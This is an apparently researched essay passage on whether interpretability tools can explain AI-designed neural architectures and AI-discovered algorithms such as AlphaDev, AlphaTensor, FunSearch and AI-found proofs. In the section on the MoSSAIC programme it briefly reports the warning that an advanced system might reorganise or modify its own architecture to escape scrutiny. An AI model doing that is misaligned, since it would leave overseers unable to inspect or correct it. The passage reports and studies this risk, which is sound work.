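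### Attributing an output to earlier tokens

Attribution is harder than in Gated DeltaNet because the two memories respond to each other's contents. Suppose a head has two keys at right angles, A and B, and its values are single numbers. Assume that every gate is 1, there is no decay, the reference point stays at zero, there is no division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. (The real design keeps $c$ below 0.36, which makes the effect smaller.) While reading a text, the head stores 8 under A and then 4 under B.

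Both memories start empty, so the first error is 8. The vector stores half of that, 4, and then supplies $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ of any prediction. The matrix stores the remaining 6 under A. At the second token, the vector already predicts 2, so the error is 2. The vector rises to 5 and supplies 2.5, and the matrix stores the remaining 1.5 under B.

| | Vector | Matrix, A | Matrix, B | Answer for A | Answer for B |
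|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first token | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| After the second token | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 4 |

The answer for A rose from 8 to 8.5, even though the second token's key was at right angles to A. In Gated DeltaNet, such a write would not change the answer for A.

The answer for B is correct. Repeating the steps with symbols in place of 8 and 4 shows that the first token contributes 1.5 to this answer through the vector and −1.5 through the matrix, for a total of zero. An analyst who examined only one of the two memories would wrongly conclude that the first token affected the answer.

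Patching can go wrong in the same way. If the first value had been 0 instead of 8, the head would end with 2 in the vector and 3 in the matrix under B, and would still answer 4. Copying only the matrix from that run into the original run gives $3 + 2.5 = 5.5$, which is not the answer in either run, so the analyst has to copy the vector and the matrix together.

An exact attribution still exists if the analyst treats the two memories as one. Liu and colleagues point out that both corrections combine into a single update of a larger memory, so it is possible to unroll the recurrence much as researchers did for Mamba. Let $\tilde a$, $\tilde e$ and $\tilde q$ be the write address, prediction address and query, each with one extra entry for the vector, and let $D$ apply the decay to the matrix part only. Then

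$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\,(w_j \odot v_j), \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \tilde q_t^\top\, T_t\, T_{t-1} \cdots T_{j+1}\, \tilde a_j, \qquad T_k = (I - \tilde a_k \tilde e_k^\top)\, D_k .$$

This gives each head one weight for each earlier token, with the keys and gates fixed at their values for the given text. In the example, the first token correctly gets zero weight in the answer for B. As in Mamba, the short convolution before the recurrence and the gate after it limit what these weights can show.

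### Code layers written during training

The second case comes from doubleAI, Amnon Shashua's startup, whose main product, Maxwell, makes software cheaper to run (Constantin, 2026, *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs*). doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run and adds small programs, which the company calls code layers, to the network. The results are self-reported.

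The agent first looks for a place in the network where a new module would help, using a measure called the phantom gradient. It assumes a module after some layer and computes which direction the module's output should point to lower the loss fastest. It then writes dozens of candidate functions and tests which one best matches that direction. The agent adds the best match to the network behind a gate $g$ that starts at zero, so nothing changes at first, and ordinary training then adjusts the gate.

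If the new layer adds $g\,f(h)$ to the stream $h$, which is the simplest arrangement that fits this description, a small gate changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\nabla_h L \cdot f(h).$$

If the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the function returns $(-1, 1)$, their dot product is −3, so a gate of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.3. Training will therefore open the gate. 网易's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, reports that one gate reached 0.58 within 100 training steps.

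| Experiment | What the agent added | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, a 12-layer language model | Three code layers | A saving of about 15% of training |
| A model with a short attention window | A cache that looks up values from outside the window | 17 points better when added during training than when present from the start |
| CLRS-Text, a set of 30 classical algorithms | Ten code layers | From 33% to 79% on problem sizes between those in the training data |
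| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two mathematics contests | Code that reads the model's own hidden states | From 64% to 71% |

Two comparisons support the idea that the programs themselves caused the improvements. In nanochat, code with scrambled logic gave the same loss curve as ordinary training. On CLRS-Text, the plain transformer still failed at the in-between sizes after twice as much training.

doubleAI calls many of the code layers "alien". Its main example is a layer of about 20 lines that went into the end of nanochat at step 1,000. As the model reads, this layer compares its earlier predictions with the words that actually followed and finds the 64 most similar places where it made errors. It then takes one step of gradient descent on the hidden representation, within a single forward pass.

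The idea is unusual for a transformer but has a close relative in this field. The delta rule in Gated DeltaNet is itself one step of gradient descent, because

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial S}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2 = (v - Sk)\,k^\top ,$$

which is the correction that the layer writes to its memory. Someone who knows linear attention could probably understand the "alien" layer in an afternoon.

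### Readable code among trained weights

Unlike a trained layer, a code layer has a source file that contains its algorithm. An analyst can therefore print a variable such as "the 64 most similar errors", which could take months of patching and alignment search to find in trained weights. The analyst can also run the layer alone on chosen inputs and check its output. The source shows everything the layer stores between tokens, which helps with patching.

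But the inputs to a code layer are hidden vectors, and training determines what those represent. A line of code that picks the 64 most similar vectors specifies exactly how similarity is calculated, but not whether similar vectors share a topic, a grammatical role or something without a name. Training also continues after the layer is added, so what the vectors represent can change, and a comment that was accurate when the agent wrote the code could be wrong by the end of the run.

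Trained layers can also come to rely on the new layer, which makes removal tests hard to interpret. Suppose a network needs an output of 10 and its trained layers reach 7. A code layer that supplies 5 is added, and over further training the other layers drop to 5. Setting the gate to zero now leaves 5, which is 2 less than before the layer was added. The code layer therefore appears to be worth 5, but adding it improved the output by only 3. A better comparison is with a copy of the model saved just before the insertion, which is easy to keep during training.

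Later layers can amplify what passes through the gate or leave it unused, so a gate value of 0.58 also doesn't measure how much the network relies on the code.

The experiment with the short attention window is the best evidence that reading a model's source code is not enough to understand it. Both versions of that model contained the same code, yet the one that received it partway through training did 17 points better. The difference must lie in the weights each version learned, and explaining it would require the ordinary interpretability tools.

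### DeepSeek reading its own layers

In the DeepSeek experiment, the model acted as the agent and modified itself. It wrote a program that reads the activations of its seven deepest layers while it solves a problem, looks for signs that the reasoning is going wrong, and goes back and recomputes if it finds any. According to 网易, no weights changed, so they could not adapt to the program. Deleting the program restores the original model exactly.

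This is the easier kind of code layer to interpret. The program is roughly a probe that triggers an action, so a researcher can test it as a probe, for instance by measuring how often it raises an alarm on correct solutions. Anyone recording activations would have to track which attempt each one came from, since the model may process the same part of a problem more than once.

The tools are harder to apply to the underlying model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a form of manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which give the model several residual streams, and some layers reuse keys and values from others. The files published as *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* already include Jacobian lenses for its predecessor, fitted on 25 prompts. One variant treats the connection weights between streams as constants. Most of the difficulty with this model therefore comes from design choices by DeepSeek's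 engineers, and little comes from the AI-written code.

### Tool by tool

The table shows how the requirements given at the start apply to both designs. The last column covers networks that kept training after the code was inserted, and assumes that the code adds its output to the stream.

| Tool | Context-First DeltaNet | Network with code layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Should work | Should work |
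| Tuned lens | Should work after fitting | Should work, but needs refitting after an insertion |
| Probe | Should work, also on the vector memory | Should work, but needs retraining after an insertion |
| Steering vector | Should work on the stream and probably on the vector memory | Should work, though code may react abruptly to a changed input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Should work on the stream and the vector; matrix updates need a special version | Should work on the stream; code variables don't need it |
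| Reading single neurons | Should work in the MLPs | Should work in the trained MLPs |
| Reading attention patterns | No patterns; unrolled weights can replace them | Patterns remain, but omit tokens that the code reads |
| Activation patching | Should work if both memories move together | Should work if the patch includes anything the code stores |
| Path patching between heads and MLP layers | Should work | Should work if the code's own contribution counts as a separate path |
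| Circuit tracing | Needs a new version that uses the unrolled weights | Needs a new version that includes the code |

A code layer could most easily mislead someone studying attention patterns. An analyst might cut every attention connection between a variable and the place where the model uses it, see no change, and conclude that the model had guessed. In the model with the cache, the code could have carried the value instead.

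Circuit tracing would need different work on each model. In Context-First DeltaNet, fixing the keys and gates makes the recurrence a weighted sum of earlier values, as the method requires of attention, but someone would still have to write the software and check the results. In the other model, a code layer may contain a choice, such as which 64 past errors to use. If the 64th error has a similarity of 0.80 and the 65th has 0.79, a tiny increase in the 65th's similarity changes nothing, but an increase of more than 0.01 puts it on the list in place of the 64th. Any method that estimates importance from gradients will miss this effect, including the faster kinds of circuit search. Actual patching would catch it, but it needs a separate run for each change.

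## Explaining algorithms that AI has discovered

AI systems have also discovered algorithms that are short programs or tables of numbers and contain no trained network. The oldest well-known case dates from 2022, so people have had time to try to explain them.

Explaining an algorithm is harder than checking or describing it. To multiply a two-digit number by 11, for example, you can write the sum of its digits between them, so 23 becomes 253. You can check this trick with a calculator and describe it by stating the rule. The explanation is that 11 is 10 + 1, so 23 × 11 is 230 + 23. This also shows why 57 needs a carry (5 + 7 is 12, so the answer is 627). Someone who can explain an algorithm can usually do something new with it, and here the same reasoning leads to a similar trick for 101.

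### One instruction fewer

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaDev to write sorting routines directly in processor instructions. It added one instruction at a time and earned a reward for programs that were correct and either short or fast. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Standard software calls such small routines repeatedly when sorting long lists.

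The clearest account of the missing instruction came five days later from a programmer outside DeepMind. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, printed the whole routine and marked the line that AlphaDev had dropped. Three of the 18 original instructions load the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three store the result. The other 12 form three groups of four, and each group puts two numbers in order:

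$$p = \min(b,c), \quad q = \max(b,c)$$

$$r = \min(a,q), \quad \text{largest} = \max(a,q)$$

$$\text{smallest} = \min(r,p), \quad \text{middle} = \max(r,p)$$

Each group begins by copying a number, so that the program doesn't lose it when it overwrites the original. AlphaDev's version omits the copy in the last group. That copy would put $r$ in the place reserved for the smallest number, which still holds $a$. If $r$ is at least as large as $p$, the program overwrites that place with $p$ anyway, so the copy has no effect. If $r$ is smaller than $p$, it is also smaller than $q$, because $p$ is never larger than $q$. So $r$ can't be $q$ and must be $a$, which is already there.

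| $a, b, c$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Place for the smallest, before the last group | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 (overwritten with $p$) |

Mankowitz and colleagues gave the same reason more briefly in the original paper. They also explained a second shortcut, for sorting eight numbers. The older code computes the minimum of A, C and D, but by then D is already at least as large as the smaller of A and C, so D can be left out.

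DeepMind's staff worked out how the algorithms worked before publishing them. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that they "reverse-engineered the algorithms" and translated them into C++, a common programming language. Outsiders still had some trouble. Justine ran the published fragment on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3, because the fragment works only if an earlier step has already put two of the numbers in order. A comment in the C++ version states this condition. Programmers who know the condition can reuse the fragment, which appears three times in the new routine for five numbers.

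Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* why ordinary compilers had not found the saving. Each group of four instructions needs its copy when considered alone. Removing a copy requires reasoning about minimums and maximums across groups, which standard compiler optimisations don't do.

### How short the routine can be

Mankowitz and colleagues also wrote that a brute-force search had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. In July 2023, Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the other has 15, uses no branches, and looks up the right order in a small table.

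Ullrich and Hack's results suggest that the original claim was true in a narrower sense. They allowed only copy, compare, and two kinds of conditional move instructions. With these, the shortest routine for three numbers has 11 instructions, or 17 including the six that load and store the numbers. For four numbers, their two-week search of every 19-instruction program found none that worked, which proved that the minimum is 20, not counting loads and stores.

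Their search also took much less computing than AlphaDev's. It found a shortest routine for three numbers in 97 milliseconds on a notebook computer, while AlphaDev needed about six minutes on specialised chips. A slower setting found all 5,602 shortest routines, including AlphaDev's. They use only 23 different combinations of instructions, and most differ from another routine only in the order of the instructions or the names of the places where they store numbers.

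The shorter routine was not always faster. In six comparisons, AlphaDev's version took 6 to 29% longer than a plain C++ routine by Neri, even though some compilers turn Neri's routine into 18 instructions. The likely reason, according to Ullrich and Hack, is that modern processors carry out this kind of copy in almost no time by relabelling where a number is stored, so removing a copy saves little.

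### Tables that anyone can check

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The ordinary method needs eight for two 2-by-2 matrices. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in the late 1960s. If the entries are $a_1$ to $a_4$ and $b_1$ to $b_4$, read row by row, the top right entry of the product is $a_1b_2 + a_2b_4$. Strassen's method computes it as

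$$a_1(b_2 - b_4) + (a_1 + a_2)\,b_4 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_4 .$$

This also takes two multiplications, but the method saves multiplications by reusing both results in other entries. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices to 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Such an algorithm is a list of 47 rows, each with three 4-by-4 tables of zeros and ones. The first table marks which entries of the first matrix to add up, the second does the same for the second matrix, and the third marks which entries of the answer to add the product of the two sums to.

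Checking all 2,256 zeros and ones is routine for a computer. For each of the 4,096 ways to choose one entry from each table, it counts the rows that have a 1 in all three places. The count must be odd for the 64 choices that belong in a correct matrix product and even for the rest.

Passing this check doesn't show why the scheme exists. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) prints in full a different scheme with 47 multiplications. Its last row adds two entries of the first matrix, multiplies the sum by the sum of eight entries of the second, and adds the result to nine of the 16 entries of the answer. This description of the row is complete, but it doesn't explain why the row uses those entries.

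AlphaTensor lowered the record for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer wrote their note within days of the AlphaTensor paper, mainly to report that they had lowered it to 95. They rewrote AlphaTensor's scheme step by step until one multiplication became unnecessary. They had found their own 4-by-4 scheme in the same way, starting from the ordinary method with 64 multiplications.

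The method, which they later called flip graphs, relies on simple algebra. If a scheme computes $p \cdot q$ and $p \cdot r$, it can compute $p \cdot (q + r)$ and $p \cdot r$ instead, since subtracting the second from the first recovers $p \cdot q$. One such step saves no multiplications, but after many of them, two products with a shared factor may end up in exactly the same entries of the answer, and one multiplication can then replace both. People therefore understand how to get from the ordinary method to 47 multiplications, but the note doesn't explain why the process can go that far.

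One of AlphaTensor's other results does have a simple explanation. A skew-symmetric matrix is one in which $a_{ji} = -a_{ij}$. Multiplying an $n$-by-$n$ matrix of this kind by a vector $b$ used to take about $n^2$ multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaTensor's solutions for small matrices led to a general method, with a proof, that takes about half as many. The saving comes from the fact that

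$$a_{ij}(b_j - b_i) = a_{ji}(b_i - b_j),$$

so one product can serve two entries of the answer. Each entry then needs just one further multiplication to correct it:

$$\sum_j a_{ij} b_j = \sum_j a_{ij}(b_j - b_i) + b_i \sum_j a_{ij} .$$

For a matrix with 100 rows, this method uses 4,950 shared products and 100 corrections, or 5,050 multiplications instead of about 10,000. The same reasoning applies to matrices of any size, including sizes AlphaTensor never tried. But for 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor found thousands of schemes that simple symmetries can't convert into one another, so explaining one might reveal little about the others.

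### Forty-eight multiplications

A scheme that works modulo 2 may not work for ordinary numbers. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a scheme that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications and is not limited to arithmetic modulo 2, but it uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

Human analysts soon removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) addresses how to convert complex schemes into ones that use only rational numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a 48-multiplication version with smaller rounding errors. Many entries in its tables are 1/4 or −1/4, so it can't run modulo 2, where 4 equals 0 and division by 4 is impossible.

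This work made the discovery more useful, but it concerns which numbers the scheme needs and how accurate it is. It doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough, and neither does a much larger result from November 2026. The number of operations needed to multiply very large $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows as $n^\omega$, where $\omega$ is 3 for the ordinary method, about 2.81 for Strassen's, and about 2.79 for a 48-multiplication scheme applied repeatedly. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For 4-by-4 matrices, this implies only that a scheme needs at least 23 multiplications ($4^{9/4}$, rounded up).

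### A program that revealed a symmetry

FunSearch, another DeepMind system, returns programs instead of tables. A language model writes many versions of a short function, an automatic test scores them, and the best go back into the model's prompt. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch to cap sets. These are sets of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. For example, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) can't all belong to one, because they add up to (3, 3), which is (0, 0) modulo 3.

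The set of all vectors made of only zeros and ones is always a valid cap set, and in eight dimensions it has 256 vectors. FunSearch found a cap set with 512, more than anyone had found before. The program it discovered gives every possible vector a priority, then adds vectors in that order, skipping any that would make the set invalid. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

The researchers read the code and noticed that the priority depended on whether a vector had the same entry at matching distances from its two ends. They used this to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction, which shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions. They claim only "a degree of understanding". Nobody had established the largest possible size in more than six dimensions, and the construction didn't show whether 512 was the maximum.

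A different FunSearch program led to a more useful insight. It built an admissible set, which can be used to combine small cap sets into large ones. The set's vectors had 12 coordinates, which the code treated as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the three coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and let FunSearch handle vectors with up to 24 coordinates.

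The result was a better lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow. The largest cap set in $n$ dimensions has roughly $C^n$ vectors, and the best earlier work had shown that $C$ is at least 2.2180. The original program raised this bound to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. The true value of $C$ could still be as high as 2.756.

The symmetry would have been harder to spot in the output, because the largest set the search found has 237,984 vectors, while the program that generates it is a few lines long. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses which ones to show the language model, which pushes the search towards readable answers.

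FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins were even easier to understand. A common human rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The FunSearch rules do this only when the fit is very tight. If an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 45 units of free space or one with 90, a FunSearch rule might choose the second, because a gap of 5 is unlikely to be filled. On one simulated test with 100,000 items, the FunSearch rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the human rule used 3.79% more.

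### A proof that experts have worked through

In mathematics, checking a proof is now clearly distinct from explaining it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which it had found with a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It states that if the value varies enough and the degree is low, some single bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

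$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3 .$$

A bit's influence is the squared change in $f$ when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

The theorem also yields an algorithm. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes after a given number of looks at its input is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can estimate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the unread bits have little effect. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer needs.

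The system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean verified it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case that August, then read the full proof and wrote an exposition for other experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, linked to the exposition on 8 November, several weeks after he first heard of the result. He had not yet understood the proof, although the conjecture is named after him. He believed it because Lean had verified it and other people had understood it.

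The proof builds on earlier human work, which probably helped its readers. The four experts could follow the argument and present it to others, but they wrote that everything came together "in a rather magical way", which suggests that parts of it still surprised them.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. It too had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "some alien craziness". With a model's help, she could extract clear statements of what one part of the proof claimed, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural construction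 might exist. This shows that a proof can be certified well before anyone can explain it, although a first reaction after one day doesn't show that this one will stay obscure.

### Programs, tables and trained weights

Like the sorting routine and the FunSearch programs, AI-written architectures are short, exact and written in a language that people already read. People explained those programs by reading them, running them on small inputs and looking for hidden assumptions. The same approach should work on the layers that language-model agents write.

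Interpretability tools will probably be better at describing the layers of an AI-designed architecture than at explaining why they help. A sorting routine has an exact definition of success, and one for three numbers can be checked by testing the six possible orders. An architecture succeeds if networks that use it train well, which depends on the data, the training algorithm and the size of the model. Someone could understand every line of a new layer's code and still not know why the layer lowers the loss. Similarly, the update rule of the optimiser Lion was readable from the start, but the theory of what it optimises came eight months later.

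Trained weights are more like AlphaTensor's tables, which is a less encouraging comparison. A scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices has 2,256 entries, all zeros and ones, and can be checked with 4,096 simple tests. Karpathy's tiny *microgpt* has almost twice as many weights, each of which can take a wide range of values, and no comparable list of tests defines what it should have learned about names. Success in explaining a 17-instruction program is therefore very weak evidence that people could explain even a network that small.

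In one respect, though, trained weights may be easier to explain. A multiplication scheme only has to make the unwanted terms cancel, so there may be no simpler reason for its entries. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and some of its parts match ideas people already have, such as the neurons for "Texas" in Llama. An analyst can look for those ideas by name, but nobody has a similar list for a table of 47 multiplications.

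## Whether AI design would make models harder to interpret

So far, AI agents have mostly redesigned parts of small models under rules that people set. Any claim about how their designs would affect interpretability if they had more freedom is therefore a prediction. People who have argued about this disagree mainly about how much of the difficulty of interpreting models comes from the architecture.

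### The case for expecting trouble

*Management of Substrate Sensitive AI Capabilities*, an overview of the MoSSAIC research programme, argues that mechanistic interpretability relies on the unstated assumptions that networks will keep roughly the same structure as they become more capable, and that this structure will remain useful for predicting what they do. A "substrate" here is any layer of a system that a researcher takes for granted. Someone who studies weights takes the architecture as fixed, and the architecture in turn relies on fixed software and chips, so a change to a lower layer can undo work on the layers above it.

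The programme's scenarios run from mild to drastic. In the mildest, the model stays the same but gains tools or an outside memory, and a probe that looks for planning inside the model misses plans kept in a file. In the second, people switch to a new architecture. In the third, AI systems design new architectures, faster and over a wider range than people do, and people have little understanding of the results or influence over them. In the most drastic, AI systems modify their own architecture.

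MoSSAIC warns that an advanced system might reorganise itself to escape scrutiny, but the argument about architecture requires only competition. A developer who insists on legible models falls behind one who doesn't, and an automated process that optimises efficiency doesn't select for models that people can understand.

People already design models in the same way, so this argument isn't specific to AI. Human engineers introduced recurrent layers, hybrids and multiple residual streams because they wanted cheaper or better models, and each change made some work for interpretability researchers. MoSSAIC counts Mamba among its examples and concedes that such shifts have been minor so far. AI-led design would make these changes faster and more varied.

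How often new architectures arrive could matter a great deal. Suppose researchers need three months to adapt their tools to a new architecture and can handle one at a time. They would keep up if a new one arrived every six months, but if one arrived every month, they would have covered only four of 12 after a year. Agents that port the tools would help with the software, but less with explaining how the models work, which has taken far longer.

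There is less evidence about the range of designs that agents would produce. Their designs so far mostly recombine familiar parts, but the agents worked within limits that ruled out many unfamiliar ones. The scenario would look much less likely if agents redesigned whole models for several generations, with nothing fixed except the task, and researchers could still adapt most of their tools with small changes. One early test of the self-modification scenario is the program that DeepSeek's model wrote to monitor its own layers. It was easier to read than the model around it, though it changed no weights.

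### Thompson's circuit

The MoSSAIC paper cites a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 as a precedent for strange machine designs. Thompson evolved it to tell two audio tones apart. According to the paper, some parts were crucial even though they weren't connected to the path from input to output, because the circuit exploited electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts.

Thompson (1997) gives a more guarded account in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The evolutionary search could use 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, with no clock or outside components. The circuit's output had to settle at one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and at another for a 10 kHz tone. The search kept 50 candidate designs at a time, tested each on the real chip and ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

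Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. The circuit used only 32 cells. A few cells mattered even though their outputs had no path to the circuit's output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, but two active connections also ran through that cell, so it was partly in the signal path. Holding another constant had only a small effect. Thompson mentioned electromagnetic coupling and interaction through the power supply as possible ways these cells influenced the circuit.

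Thompson later found that the odd cells all lay on or next to wires whose delays were important, and that varying those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells. The circuit was inactive during each pulse of a tone, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it responded correctly to the pulse's length. The analysis explained how the circuit turned this response into a steady output, but not how the chip had stored the length. Even so, the analysis showed that the circuit was very unlikely to suddenly misbehave after running for a long time, because every pulse returned the circuit to a fixed logical state.

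Thompson's circuit is a real precedent, but analysts understood more of it than short accounts suggest. It also relied on physics that a neural network's designer can't normally use. When Thompson moved the best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Anyone can copy a network's weights to another machine, and reading an activation doesn't disturb it, whereas probing Thompson's circuit sometimes stopped it from working. The nearest equivalent in language models is rounding error, which can make a mixture-of-experts router choose a different expert. The comparison would be much closer if AI systems designed analogue chips along with the models that run on them.

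Thompson's paper also makes a less famous but more relevant point, that the evolved circuit had no separate modules, which was unsurprising because nothing in the search favoured them. Human engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they couldn't design it otherwise. A search that tests only the whole system's behaviour doesn't need to do this. Language-model agents fall between the two because they use the vocabulary of human papers and name their components. If agents that received no reward for modularity kept producing designs whose parts had separate, testable functions, Thompson's circuit would be a poor guide to their designs.

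### Whether uniform matrices are already the best option

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common view that large matrices of trained numbers are what makes AI models opaque. The post argues that a capable system probably has to consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, since both brains and successful AI systems do. Among such systems, it argues, those that use synchronized matrix operations are the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in an analogue device could be a major undertaking.

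The post attributes most of the remaining difficulty to the subject matter, because a model of all written text has to represent everything people write about. Any model that predicts text as well as a transformer should therefore be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

If that is right, AI-designed architectures can't make models much harder to interpret, because the difficulty comes mostly from the text. But one reader of the post argued from the same premises that if synchronous matrices are the most readable option, most departures from them will be harder to read, and today's models might help to design such successors.

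Some evidence counts against the claim about subject matter. In Cammarata's comparison of image classifiers, nearly all the neurons in the last layer became interpretable when the architecture improved and the data stayed the same. Gao and colleagues also got much smaller circuits by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. The post allows for such improvements, since it doesn't present current systems as the most interpretable possible. Its boldest prediction would be wrong if someone trained a model that matched a large transformer at predicting text and was easy to interpret from the start.

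Other readers objected that a model doesn't have to be uniform. Its builders could separate its knowledge of the world from its goals and from the policy that chooses its actions. The policy could then be simple even if the knowledge stayed hard to read. They could also give arithmetic to an ordinary algorithm, which is shorter and more reliable than what a language model learns. *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes and questions the purest form of this hope, a clean, carefully commented program for general intelligence.

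Separate modules would make a model easier to interpret if each did what it was labelled as doing, but training doesn't enforce this. Researchers expected the attention layers in hybrid models to handle exact lookup, but Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers determined what to look up. Similarly, a module labelled "goals" could end up storing facts, while other modules learned to store goals. This could be tested by swapping the goal modules of two models that have the same design but different goals. The swap should exchange the models' goals without changing their knowledge. If their behaviour doesn't change, or their knowledge is exchanged too, the design hasn't separated goals from knowledge.

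### What hardware preserves

AI chips gain most of their speed from multiplying large, regular matrices, so a design made of many small, irregular steps leaves much of the chip idle. Automated searches such as ASI-ARCH favor designs that suit the chips when they limit how long a design may take to train. AI-designed models will therefore probably still consist mostly of matrix operations as long as they run on such chips.

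The hardware argument is a weaker reason to expect that today's tools will work on AI-designed architectures. Recurrent states, parallel residual streams and attention over earlier layers all run as matrix operations, yet each removes or changes something that a tool needs. Efficient code can also hide values that are still part of the mathematics, as when fast attention code never returns the attention weights. The hardware argument does support the expectation that a model's activations will remain arrays of numbers that a program can read and overwrite, which is enough for probes and patching but not for circuit tracing. The argument would be weaker if irregular designs began to outperform regular ones under realistic time limits. doubleAI's code layers are a small step in that direction.

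### Whether different architectures learn the same things

An unfamiliar architecture would be easier to interpret if it learned features and circuits like those already found in transformers. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations also converge. They find good support for the weak version and less for the strong one.

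Wang and colleagues' comparison of Mamba and Pythia also found matching features at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 5 of the 12-layer Pythia most likely had its counterpart around layer 10 of the 24-layer Mamba. The two models' induction circuits were similar in structure too. But a direct comparison of Pythia's neurons with Mamba's channels found almost no matches. Earlier work had found that just 1 to 5% of neurons match even between transformers that differ only in their random starting point. A catalogue of one model's neurons is therefore of little use for interpreting another model, whether a human or an AI designed it.

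*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly found that two copies of a small transformer trained from different seeds learned the same features, but along directions that matched only after a rotation. It predicts that once the rotation is known, tools defined on activations, such as probes and steering vectors, will transfer better than tools defined on weights.

Some apparent counterexamples have weakened on closer study. Researchers had reported that networks with different architectures learn unrelated ways to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the networks share the same class of geometric shapes. Two networks can also look different because the explanations of them are unfinished. Barez and colleagues describe a series of papers on toy networks trained on a related task, in which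 a second team found the first explanation incomplete and a third team found gaps in both.

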